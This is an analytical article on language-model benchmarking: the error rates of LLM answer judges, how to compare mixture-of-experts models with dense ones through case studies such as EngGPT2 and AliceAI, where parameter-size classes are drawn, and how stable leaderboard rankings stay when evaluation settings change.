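| Model | Share of accepted answers that were correct | Share of correct answers accepted |
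|---|---|---|
| General-Verifier, 1.5 billion parameters | 90% | 86% |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 90% | 78% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 79% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no special training | 84% | 51% |

In the difficult cases, which were a minority of all responses, about one in ten of the answers that the best two models accepted was wrong. When Huang and colleagues applied Math-Verify first and then passed the answers it rejected to a language model, recall rose by about 3 points and more than 98% of all accepted answers were still correct. For short mathematical answers, this combination looks better than either method alone.

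### Wrong answers that a judge accepts

A language model used alone to check answers can accept far too many wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports error rates for two kinds of checker on MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

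We can work out what such errors do to a comparison. If a model's true accuracy is p, the checker wrongly rejects a share r of correct answers, and it wrongly accepts a share w of wrong ones, then:

`measured score = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × w`

If two models have true accuracies of 80% and 60%, the rule-based checker scores them at 71.7% and 53.8%, which reduces the gap from 20 points to 17.9. The language-model checker scores them at 73.8% and 63.7%, a gap of about 10 points. The order stays the same because each checker's error rates are the same for both models, but noise can more easily hide a smaller gap.

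Not all judges err in the same direction. Gupta and Joshi cite another model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2% of wrong answers in one test and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. An evaluator therefore needs error rates for the specific judge and kind of question.

Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi describe tests with responses that were only a single symbol or a phrase that opens a line of reasoning. Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. On a benchmark with truncated responses, some models could get credit for answers they never reached. xVerify did much better in Huang and colleagues' tests, accepting at most about 1% of several kinds of meaningless response.

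Partly correct answers can also receive undeserved credit. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, OpenAI's o3 marked sets as correct when they contained only some of the required solutions. Benchmarks differ on whether this is an error, but most mathematics tests count an incomplete set as wrong.

More recent judges come close to human decisions, even on questions about obscure facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) had three graduate students check verdicts by GPT-5.6-Sol on the answers of four leading models. The figures are the percentage of questions on which each model recalled everything required:

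| Model | Human annotators | GPT-5.6-Sol as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 44.46 | 45.84 | 1.38 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 40.40 | 41.86 | 1.46 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 36.75 | 38.76 | 2.01 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 35.21 | 36.13 | 0.92 |

The judge and the annotators agreed on 90% to 93% of the verdicts for each model. Most of the disagreements cancelled out, so the judge's scores were only 0.9 to 2 points higher than the annotators', and the ranking stayed the same. The increase was largest for the judge's own model, GPT-5.6-Sol, whose lead over Claude-Opus-4.8 widened from 1.5 points to 2.6. Four models are too few to show that the judge favours its own answers, but a 1.1-point change is large enough to reverse a lead of less than a point.

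## Comparing mixture-of-experts models with dense ones

Even with perfect scoring, evaluators must decide which models to compare with each other. This is hardest for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token and so has two sizes, total and active. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*. EngGPT2, from the Italian company Engineering Ingegneria Informatica, has 16 billion parameters in total, of which about 3 billion are active.

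### Choosing rivals for EngGPT2

Sassella and colleagues plotted popular open models by total and active parameters. Dense models lay along a diagonal, since all their parameters are active, and mixture-of-experts models formed a separate cluster. The team picked popular models from both groups:

- four dense Italian models with 7 to 14 billion parameters
- seven dense international models with 3 to 12 billion
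- three mixture-of-experts models with 16 to 21 billion total and about 3 to 4 billion active parameters
- GPT-5 nano, a commercial model of undisclosed size, as a reference point

The team ran all the models on eight benchmarks and gave each benchmark equal weight in the overall average. The table below shows EngGPT2's rank among the tested models with 12 to 21 billion total parameters and among those with 2.7 to 4 billion active parameters. Parameter counts are in billions.

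| Model | Total | Active | Average score | Rank by total size | Rank by active size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 4 | 82.0 | – | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 3.6 | 80.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 12 | 73.0 | 2 | – |
| **EngGPT2** | 16 | 3 | 65.9 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 4 | 61.0 | – | 4 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 16 | 3 | 56.0 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 3 | 55.0 | – | 6 |
| Velvet-14B | 14 | 14 | 43.0 | 5 | – |
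| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 16.4 | 2.7 | 36.0 | 6 | 7 |

EngGPT2 ranks third of six when models are grouped by total size and third of seven when they are grouped by active size. Its standing hardly changes, partly because the other three mixture-of-experts models are in both groups. Compared with only the dense models, it would rank second of three by total size and second of four by active size.

EngGPT2's third place is not very secure. If we treat the averages as independent, its lead over Gemma 3 4B is only about one standard error, which would also cover much of its gap to Gemma 3 12B. That lead also shrinks from about 5 points to less than 1 without AIME, a mathematics competition on which EngGPT2 scores 49.2% and Gemma 3 4B 12.5%.

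### Results by benchmark

The next table gives EngGPT2's score on each benchmark and the scores of the best dense model in each group. Most scores are averages over several settings.

| Benchmark | EngGPT2 | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-4B | EngGPT2's rank by total size (of 6) | Rank by active size (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 49.2 | 20.0 | 70.8 | 2 | 3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.2 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 3 | 3 |
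| GSM8K | 86.4 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 3 | 3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 68.6 | 82.0 | 96.3 | 4 | 5 |
| MMLU | 73.2 | 76.4 | 82.8 | 3 | 3 |
| ITALIC (Italian language and culture) | 60.9 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 3 | 3 |
| RULER (long texts) | 60.0 | 87.5 | 90.9 | 4 | 6 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 49.1 | 58.2 | 68.5 | 3 | 3 |

The parameter count used to group models by size matters most on RULER. EngGPT2's score there falls from 79.5% on texts of about 4,000 tokens to 42.6% at about 32,000. The small dense models handle long texts much better, while Velvet-14B's score drops to zero at the longest setting.

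On HumanEval, EngGPT2's rank depends more on the number of attempts allowed per problem than on whether models are grouped by total or active size. With one attempt, it solves 45.2% of problems and ranks fourth in the total-size group and fifth in the active-size group. When one success in eight attempts is enough, it solves 92.1% and ranks second by total size and third by active size.

The choice of comparison models also matters more than how size is counted. EngGPT2 ranks first among the five Italian models, with an average almost 17 points above the next best, but fourth of five when compared with the four international dense models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Some of the other Italian models lost points because of formatting. FastwebMIIA-7B, for example, scored 59.3% in one ITALIC setting but 0.3% in another, where it often stopped before giving an answer. Correcting the lower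 score would add less than 2 points to its overall average, so such formatting problems don't explain EngGPT2's lead.

Parameter counts explain little of the variation in this study. EngGPT2, Moonlight and DeepSeek-MoE have nearly the same total and active parameter counts, yet their average scores range from 36% to 66%. The models differ in age and training, and only EngGPT2 was trained to reason at length before answering.

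### What each count costs

EngGPT2's 16 billion parameters take up 32 GB of memory at two bytes each. All of them have to be available because the model may use any of the experts for the next token. Computation depends on the number of active parameters, which are the ones the model uses for a given token. A model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so EngGPT2, with about 3 billion active, needs about 6 billion operations per token.

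| Model | Memory for parameters | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | 32 GB | about 6 billion |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24 GB | about 24 billion |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 GB | about 8 billion |

*Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how to configure mixture-of-experts models, notes that adding experts requires almost no extra computation but uses more memory.

The total parameter count is therefore useful to someone who needs to know whether a model fits on their hardware. The active count is more useful to someone who has plenty of memory and pays for computation. Both have an upper limit, so either would accept a smaller model that scores higher. In the EngGPT2 study, four dense models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral-3-8B) need less memory than EngGPT2 and have higher average scores. None of the tested models with 3 billion or fewer active parameters beats it. EngGPT2 is thus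 a poor choice when memory is the limit and a reasonable one when computation is, although Qwen3-4B scores 16 points higher with about a third more computation.

The active count is only a rough guide to speed. Verma measured two Qwen3 models:

| Model | Active parameters | Memory used | Tokens per second | GSM8K, 256 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | about 70 GB | 4,618 | 93.75% |
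| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | about 17 GB | 12,767 | 92.58% |

The mixture-of-experts model has fewer active parameters but produced tokens at little more than a third of the dense model's speed. One likely cause is that a server handles many requests at once. Different tokens need different experts, so the hardware has to read far more than 3 billion parameters from memory. The two models differ in more than their architecture, however, so the measurements don't isolate the effect of having experts. Their accuracy differs by three problems, which could easily be chance.

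For a single user, speed follows the number of active parameters more closely. The Hacker News user coder543 estimated the maximum speed by dividing a machine's memory bandwidth by the amount of data it must read per token. At half a byte per parameter, 3 billion active parameters take up 1.5 GB, so a machine that reads 273 GB per second could produce at most 182 tokens per second. A dense model with 24 billion parameters could produce at most 78, even on a graphics card that reads 936 GB per second.

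According to Epoch AI, a mixture-of-experts model is cheaper to run than a dense model with the same number of total parameters, but more expensive than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. Matching models by either number alone therefore compares models with different running costs.

### Dense models matched on each count

The models in the EngGPT2 study came from different developers, so differences in training could hide the effect of size. *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (Wael, 2026) removed most of those differences by training three small models on the same data with the same procedure. One was a mixture-of-experts model with four experts per layer, two of which process each token. The other two were dense, one matched to the first model's active parameter count and the other to its total parameter count.

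The training data was TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. Wael compared the models by validation loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token in text held back from training, so lower is better. Each figure is the average of three runs with different random starting points.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
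| Dense, matched on active | 14.89 million | 14.89 million | 1.6545 |
| Mixture of experts | 21.06 million | 14.77 million | 1.5788 |
| Dense, matched on total | 21.06 million | 21.06 million | 1.5608 |

The mixture-of-experts model had a loss 0.076 lower than the dense model with the same number of active parameters, and 0.018 higher than the dense model with the same total number. The order was the same in all three runs, and each model's loss varied by only about 0.002 between runs. Whether the mixture-of-experts model does better therefore depends on whether the evaluator matches active or total parameters.

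Comparing the models by active parameters may slightly favor the mixture of experts. It is narrower than the dense model and has fewer embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary. It therefore has 7.1 million active parameters in the rest of the network, compared with 5.3 million in the dense model.

An experiment this small can show that the two ways of matching give different winners even with the same data and training procedure, but not how large the gaps would be for models a thousand times bigger, or whether a lower loss on children's stories would mean better answers on MMLU. Wael makes no claim about either. The dense model's lead at equal total size also shrank sharply during training, so the result might have changed with more data.

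Another small experiment on TinyStories found the opposite result at equal total size. In *Unifying Mixture of Experts and Multi-Head Latent Attention for Efficient Language Models*, Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) report 53.9 million parameters for both models. The mixture of experts has a perplexity of 8.09 and the dense model 8.54 (perplexity is another form of the loss, so lower is again better). But it is doubtful that the sizes match, because elsewhere the paper describes its main mixture-of-experts model as having the same depth and width as the dense one, with 64 experts that are each a quarter of the size of a normal feed-forward block, the part of a layer that the experts replace. A model built that way would have several times as many parameters as the dense one.

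Better evidence comes from larger models. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) finds that a well-configured mixture of experts can outperform a dense model of the same total size with the same training computation, but needs more data to do so. If each token requires a fifth as much computation, the model has to train on five times as many tokens to use the same total. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), based on more than 280 models with up to 5 billion total parameters, likewise finds that a mixture of experts can match a dense model's loss with the same training computation and less memory.

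There is therefore good evidence that mixture-of-experts models outperform dense ones with the same number of active parameters. When total parameters are equal, which type does better depends on the model's configuration and the amount of training data.

### AliceAI and its unequal rivals

Comparing only mixture-of-experts models doesn't remove the problem, because they differ in the share of parameters they activate. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) presents a base model with 80 billion total and about 3 billion active parameters. Yandex describes the model's results on hard reasoning tests as leading among open base models "of comparable size". On those tests, it compared the model with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B.

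| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | AliceAI-80B-A3B | Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 35 billion | 80 billion | 120 billion |
| Active parameters | 3 billion | 3 billion | 12 billion |
| WikiWebFacts (Russian facts) | 62.4 | 86.5 | 72.8 |
| TriviaQA (English facts) | 71.4 | 79.0 | 89.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 63.2 | 66.8 | 69.9 |
| MATH-500 | 81.9 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding, one example) | 50.4 | 50.5 | 50.4 |

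Qwen activates as many parameters as AliceAI but stores less than half as many. Nemotron stores one and a half times as many parameters as AliceAI and activates four times as many. The other two outside models in the report, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also store and activate more parameters than AliceAI.

In the report's main table of 20 tests, AliceAI beats Qwen on 19 and Nemotron on 15. The wins over Qwen could come from better training or from the extra 45 billion stored parameters, and the scores don't show which. Size can't explain the wins over Nemotron, which has more parameters, both stored and active.

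Training data probably explains many of those wins. Twelve of the 20 tests are in Russian, and Yandex built most of them around questions its own users ask. AliceAI leads Nemotron by 13.7 points on Russian facts but trails it by 10.8 points on English ones. Yandex's previous model, with 235 billion total parameters, scores about the same as AliceAI on WikiWebFacts and 5 points higher on TriviaQA.

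Matching models on both total and active parameters is likely to get harder. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that developers are increasing total parameters faster than active ones. For example, between Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the total rose by 69% while the active count fell.

A model's name may also give only one of its sizes. Llama 4 Scout is labelled "17B" after its active parameters but has 109 billion in total. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 218 GB, compared with 140 GB for the dense Llama 3.3 70B. In the AG News study, which included both, Scout was therefore the smaller model by computation but the larger by memory.

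### The square-root rule

A popular rule of thumb combines the two counts into the size of a supposedly equivalent dense model:

`dense equivalent = √(total parameters × active parameters)`

For EngGPT2, this gives √(16 × 3), or about 6.9 billion, the geometric mean of the two counts. It lies halfway between them on a logarithmic scale because 6.9 is about 2.3 times 3, and 16 is about 2.3 times 6.9.

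The rule goes back at least to May 2024, when Albert Jiang of Mistral gave a talk at Stanford about the company's Mixtral models. Recall's *Stanford CS25* (2024), an automatic summary of the talk, includes the rule with the caveat that capability also depends on training quality and on how efficiently a model learns from its data. The summary garbles several model names, so Jiang may have put the rule differently. It includes no measurements to support the rule.

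Later uses of the formula don't supply evidence either. Alan Thompson's online calculator applies it without giving any. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a related formula that discounts only the experts' parameters, and justifies it by the intuition that capacity should lie between the two parameter counts. coder543 calls the rule outdated, also without giving data.

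Wael's experiment allows a rough test of the rule, which equates the mixture-of-experts model with a dense model of √(21.06 × 14.77), or 17.6 million parameters. Its loss is about 81% of the way from the smaller dense model's loss to the larger one's. Interpolating between the two suggests that a dense model would need nearly 20 million parameters to match it. The rule therefore underestimates this model, though the interpolation uses only two dense models, both tiny.

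*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) provides similar but indirect evidence for much larger models. It tests how well a simple classifier can use a model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones, which is a different task from answering benchmark questions. Two mixture-of-experts models could be compared with dense models from the same family. Both performed like dense models whose size was closer to the total parameter count than to the active count on a logarithmic scale, so the square-root rule would again match them to dense models that are too small.

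No single formula is likely to work for every task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measured how many facts 41 mixture-of-experts models could recall. Total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in their scores and active parameters for 41%, as we would expect if facts are spread over all the experts. In *MobileMoE* (2026), small mixture-of-experts models had their largest advantage over dense ones on knowledge and reading tests. A mixture-of-experts model may therefore perform like a larger dense model on a trivia test than on a reasoning test.

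EngGPT2's results can't confirm or refute the rule. Six of the dense models in that study have 7 to 8 billion parameters, close to the predicted 6.9 billion. EngGPT2 ranks third when grouped with them, as it did in the other two groups. But the six models' averages range from 21% for Minerva-7B to 83% for Qwen3-8B, so almost any score would fit a model of this size.

The rule also hides differences in memory use that matter to buyers. A dense model with 6.9 billion parameters needs about 14 GB of memory, EngGPT2 needs 32 GB, and a model with 48 billion total and 1 billion active parameters would need 96 GB, but the rule gives all three the same size.

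## Where the boundaries of a size class are drawn

Evaluators who compare only dense models don't have to choose between total and active parameters, but they must still decide where a size class begins and ends and whether to count the embedding table's parameters. This table stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the model's vocabulary.

*PCMIND-2.1-KAIYUAN-2B Technical Report* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without that table. The team's own model, Kaiyuan-2B, is a fully open base model, meaning that they published its training data, code and parameters.

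### Why a large vocabulary inflates a small model's total

The embedding table has one row per token, and each row is as long as the vectors the model works with. Kaiyuan-2B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers, so one table contains:

`151,936 × 2,048 = 311,164,928 parameters`

A language model looks up the vector for each input token in a table. At the output, it compares its final vector with every row of a table to calculate the probability of each possible next token. Many small models use the same table for both steps, but Kaiyuan-2B stores two, which together hold 0.62 billion of its 2.03 billion parameters (31%).

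In a larger model with the same vocabulary, the embedding table takes up a smaller share of the parameters because the rest of the network grows faster. Embeddings make up about 27% of Qwen3-0.6B's parameters and 10% of Qwen3-4B's.

### Kaiyuan-2B in two plots

Luo and colleagues plotted each model's average score on 15 tests against its total parameter count, then against its parameter count without embeddings. The table gives the numbers for seven of the models, with parameters in billions. The first five are fully open.

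| Model | Total | Embeddings | Without embeddings | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.48 | 0.41 | 1.07 | 48.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 | 0.10 | 1.61 | 51.9 |
| **Kaiyuan-2B** | 2.03 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 59.1 |
| YuLan-Mini | 2.42 | 0.38 | 2.04 | 61.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3.08 | 0.26 | 2.81 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.72 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 68.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.61 | 0.59 | 2.02 | 53.3 |

Kaiyuan-2B has 19% more total parameters than SmolLM2-1.7B, which might explain some of its 7-point lead. Without embeddings, it has 12% fewer, so its size can't explain the lead. If we plot score against size and draw a straight line between the fully open models on either side of Kaiyuan-2B, its score is 2.8 points above the line when we count all parameters and 8.4 points above it when we exclude embeddings.

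Counting embeddings also changes which model leads a class of fully open models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. SmolLM2-1.7B leads by total parameters, because Kaiyuan-2B is just over the limit. If embeddings are excluded, Kaiyuan-2B falls within the class and leads it.

The 7-point lead is uncertain. Luo and colleagues took other models' maths and coding scores from official reports where they could, so the averages combine results from different evaluators. They also focused their training on Chinese, maths and code. On the nine English tests of knowledge and reasoning, Kaiyuan-2B leads SmolLM2-1.7B by only 1.7 points.

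Luo and colleagues justify leaving embeddings out of the parameter count partly on the grounds that embeddings need little computation per parameter. This is true of the input table, where the model only looks up a row, but the model multiplies by the whole output table for every token it generates. If we count one table per model, Kaiyuan-2B and Qwen3-1.7B each have 1.72 billion parameters and SmolLM2-1.7B has 1.71 billion. The three models therefore need about the same computation per generated token, although Kaiyuan-2B uses the most memory.

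### Names that understate the total

Luo and colleagues note that developers do not agree on which parameter count to put in a model's name. The "2B" in Kaiyuan-2B is its total parameter count, while Gemma 2 2B has 2.02 billion parameters without embeddings and 2.61 billion with them.

The name Gemma 7B understates the model's size, whether or not embedding parameters are counted. *Gemma* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on the first Gemma models, lists 786,825,216 embedding parameters and 7,751,248,896 others, for a total of 8.54 billion. The embedding table is large because Gemma uses a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, designed to cover many languages.

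The report compares Gemma 7B with "similarly sized" models and gives it an average of 56.9 on 18 benchmarks, against 54.5 for Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B has 7.2 billion parameters, according to a Qwen model card. Gemma 7B has 1.3 billion more, which may account for some of its 2.4-point lead.

### A boundary that chooses the winner

A small change in a class boundary can change which model comes first. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) gives scores for many models under largely standardised prompts. Five of these models, though old, illustrate the effect. Their parameter counts, in billions, come from Qwen's model card, which does not include Yi 6B.

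| Model | Total | Without embeddings | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.2 | 7.0 | 56.6 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 7.7 | 6.5 | 62.6 |
| Yi 6B | – | – | 64.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 8.5 | 7.8 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.0 | 7.0 | 66.8 |

Four plausible definitions of the class produce four different winners, if we take Yi 6B's name as its size:

| Models in the class | Winner |
|---|---|
| At least 7 and less than 8 billion in total | Qwen1.5 7B |
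| At least 6 and less than 8 billion in total | Yi 6B |
| "7B" in the name | Gemma 7B |
| 6 to 9 billion in total | Llama 3 8B |

Llama's lead over Gemma could be chance, but the other gaps are probably too large to be chance on a test with about 14,000 questions. Llama 3 8B is smaller than Gemma 7B by both counts, yet a 7B class based on names would include Gemma and exclude Llama.

The lower limit is harder to justify than the upper one. Someone whose hardware can run Qwen1.5 7B can normally also run Yi 6B, so leaving out Yi 6B because it is too small hides a better option.

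### Size classes in late 2026

Artificial Analysis compares models with downloadable parameters only within four size classes, which its page *Gemma 4 26B A4B* lists:

- Tiny: up to 4 billion parameters
- Small: 4 to 40 billion
- Medium: 40 to 150 billion
- Large: more than 150 billion

The limits evidently apply to total parameters, since the Small class includes models with only 3 billion active parameters. The firm groups commercial models by price instead.

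Other organisations use different boundaries. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, describes a usage report by OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In that report, models are small below 15 billion parameters, medium from 15 to 70 billion and large from 70 billion. A model with 27 billion parameters is therefore medium under these boundaries but small under the previous ones.

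The limit also affects current rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks models by its Progress Index, a statistical estimate of general capability based on many tests. In November 2026, Nanbeige4.3-33B led the Small class with 306, ahead of Qwen3.8 27B with 303. Lowering the limit to 30 billion parameters would put Qwen3.8 27B first, but that change depends on a gap of only 3 points. Lowering it to 15 billion would put K2 Horizon 7B first with 263, which is 43 points below Nanbeige4.3-33B.

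The Small class is also very wide. At two bytes per parameter, its models need between 8 and 80 GB of memory, so someone who can run the smallest may be unable to run most of the others.

Even among the smallest models, names can understate size. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, MiniCPM5-2B has 2.6 billion parameters and Nanbeige4.1-3B has 3.9 billion. If the limit were 2 billion, MiniCPM5-2B would lead with 221 points when models are grouped by name, but grouping by actual size would exclude it and leave LFM3-1.7B in the lead with 216.

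Google's Gemma 4 E2B brings back the question of embeddings in an extreme form. The "E" stands for "effective", and Google DeepMind gives its size as 2.3 billion effective parameters, or 5.1 billion with embeddings. Besides the usual embedding table, the model has a smaller one for each of its 35 layers. *Gemma 4* (2026), a technical blog post, gives their dimensions:

`262,144 tokens × 256 numbers × 35 layers = 2.35 billion parameters`

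The model only looks up rows in these tables, so they add little computation. But they make up almost half of the total and place the model in the Small class, while its effective size would place it in Tiny.

### What equal size leaves unequal

In 2018, before today's large language models, Merity, Keskar and Socher warned in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* that parameter count is generally a "poor proxy for the complexity and hardware requirements" of a model. They compared two kinds of recurrent network with the same model settings, and one took 726 milliseconds per training batch while the other took 233. They accepted parameter count as a useful measure for small devices with limited memory, or when the count is so high that the model needs unusual resources.

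Models of equal size can also differ in their training. Kaiyuan-2B closely follows the design of Qwen3-1.7B and has the same number of parameters, excluding embeddings, but it scores 9.4 points lower. Luo and colleagues trained it on 2.2 trillion tokens and give 36 trillion as an example of the amount used for the Qwen series. They think this difference is the likely reason for the gap, though the quality of the data may also differ.

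A size class can also mix models of different generations, and training methods improve between generations. In April 2026, Gemma 4 E4B scored 19 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Gemma 3n E4B, from the previous generation, scored 6 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

A model with more parameters can need less memory than one with fewer if it is stored at lower numerical precision, meaning fewer bits per parameter. Google estimates that Gemma 4 E2B needs 11.4 GB at 16 bits, while Gemma 4 12B, which has more than twice as many parameters, needs 6.7 GB at 4 bits. The 12B model scores 77.2% on MMLU-Pro and E2B scores 60.0%. Google DeepMind does not give the precision used for these scores, and storing the 12B model's parameters at 4 bits may lower its score. If the loss is small, the 12B model is the better choice for someone with 8 GB of memory.

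Models of equal size can also reason for very different lengths of time. On the Progress Index, Qwen3.8 27B scores 303 at its highest reasoning setting, 290 at medium, 283 at low and 262 without reasoning. Without reasoning, it scores about the same as K2 Horizon 7B, a model roughly a quarter of its size. Models also differ greatly in how much they write. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 E4B* reports that this model generated 17.5 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, while the median for comparable models was 85.7 million.

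### Other ways to group models

Cost per task takes reasoning length into account. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 E2B* defines it as the weighted average cost, in dollars, of a task in the Intelligence Index. Suppose one model costs $0.20 per million tokens and writes 50,000 tokens per task, while another costs $0.50 per million and writes 10,000. The first model is cheaper per token but costs 1 cent per task, while the second costs half a cent.

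But prices include discounts and profit margins, and they can change while the model stays the same. They are also of little use to people who run models on their own hardware. Some models have no price, including Nanbeige4.3-33B, the leader of the Small class.

Grouping by memory suits people who run models on their own hardware, and it accounts for differences in precision. It doesn't show differences in speed or length of reasoning. Google's estimates also leave out the memory for the prompt and response, which grows with their length, so a model that barely fits on a graphics card may run out of memory during a long answer.

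Training compute is a better basis for judging how efficiently developers train their models. Luo and colleagues use a common estimate:

`C = 6 × N × D`

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. YuLan-Mini has 2.42 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.08 trillion tokens, which took about 1.6 × 10²² operations. Kaiyuan-2B, with 2.03 billion parameters and 2.2 trillion tokens, took about 2.7 × 10²². YuLan-Mini is the larger model, but it took about 40% less compute to train and scores 2.6 points higher.

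Training compute doesn't reflect the cost of using a model afterwards. The formula can also leave out compute used to train other models. Meta made the small Llama 3.2 models by cutting down larger Llama models and training the results to imitate larger ones, so the formula would miss much of the compute behind them. For many commercial models, outsiders know neither N nor D.

The European Open Source AI Index groups models by performance, with a "Latest" class for those that do best on popular benchmarks. This separates current models from outdated ones, but using these classes to compare benchmark scores would be circular, because any setting that raised a model's score could also move it into a higher class.

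A plot of score against size needs no size classes. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Open Source Models* has one plot for total parameters and one for active parameters, each with a Pareto line marking the models that no model of the same or smaller size outperforms. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page plots models' Elo ratings against total size. Readers can apply their own size limit to these plots and see whether a slightly smaller model does nearly as well.

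Whoever draws the plot must still choose which parameters to count, and Kaiyuan-2B's two plots show how much that choice can matter. The Pareto line can also make a tiny, uncertain lead look decisive, because a model drops off the line if a smaller one scores even a fraction of a point higher.

A parameter count can understate how much computation a model uses, even when people agree on the count. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis placed Inkling 2 Mini on the Pareto line for active parameters. Inkling 2 Mini is a looped transformer, which passes each token through some of the same layers several times. If the count includes each parameter only once, the model uses more computation than its position on the plot suggests.

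## Re-evaluations in which the ranking barely moved

Researchers are more likely to report a change of settings when it reorders models, so published examples probably make rankings look less stable than they are. Some studies have measured how far a ranking moved when the prompts, the answer extractor or the evaluator changed, and several found little movement.

### Eleven models and many versions of MMLU

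Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested 11 open models under more than 22 settings, mostly on MMLU. Their main message is that leaderboards are sensitive to small details, but several of their changes hardly affected the order:

| Change to MMLU | Pairs reversed, of 55 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples instead of none | 2 | 0.93 |
| Trivial examples instead of none | 2 or 3 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
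| Five examples from another subject instead of the same one | 1 or 2 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Options listed, but scored by their text instead of their letter | 8 | 0.71 |
| Rare symbols instead of the letters A to D | 10 | 0.64 |
| Cloze instead of multiple-choice | 13 | 0.53 |
| Correct option always in first place | 15 | 0.45 |

The paper does not print a tau for the first row, but it follows from the baseline scores.

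The tau values that Alzahrani and colleagues print are ordinary tau, although they say that they report a rescaled measure, (tau + 1)/2. The rescaled measure is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order. The share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau)/2, as *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) notes. On the rescaled measure, a printed 0.927 would mean that 4 of the 55 pairs had changed order. But the accuracies in the paper show only 2 reversals, which gives an ordinary tau of (53 − 2)/55, or 0.927. The rankings therefore agree more closely than the paper's definition implies.

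The trivial examples were simple questions written by GPT-4, and the models could learn little from them except the format. With the first of three such sets, all 11 models scored 0.9 to 4.1 points lower than with five real examples, but their ranking did not change.

The order was so stable because the models lost similar amounts. In one of the two versions tested, examples from another subject lowered the models' scores by between 0.3 and 2.8 points, so two models could change places only if their original scores were within 2.5 points of each other. Only 8 of the 55 pairs were that close, and 2 of those 8 reversed. By contrast, switching to cloze lowered Llama2-7B's score by 1 point and Yi-34B's by 24. It also reduced the gap between the best and worst models from 32 points to 9, and Yi-6B fell from third place to eighth.

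Scores can change by large and uneven amounts while the ranking stays almost the same. On ARC-Challenge, switching from cloze to answer letters raised Yi-34B's score by 29 points and lowered Llama2-7B's by 4, but reversed the order of only 4 of the 55 model pairs. The models that were already ahead mostly gained the most, which widened the existing gaps.

These MMLU runs compared the probabilities of the answer letters. The choice of examples could matter more when models write out their answers and copy the format of the examples.

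### Shuffled options

The paper also reports a tau of 0.564 after shuffling the answer options, so 12 of the 55 pairs of models changed order. This test had only 300 questions, from three subjects in which the researchers had rewritten order-dependent options such as "all of the above". At 40% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.8 points. Apart from the leader, every model was within 2.7 points of the next one down, so chance could explain much of the reordering, though probably not Yi-6B's loss of 8.3 points.

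Alzahrani and colleagues also ran a test on all 14,042 questions in which they shuffled the options together with their letters. Only 3 pairs of models changed order, giving a tau of 0.89. This test differs from the first in size and also in that each option kept its letter.

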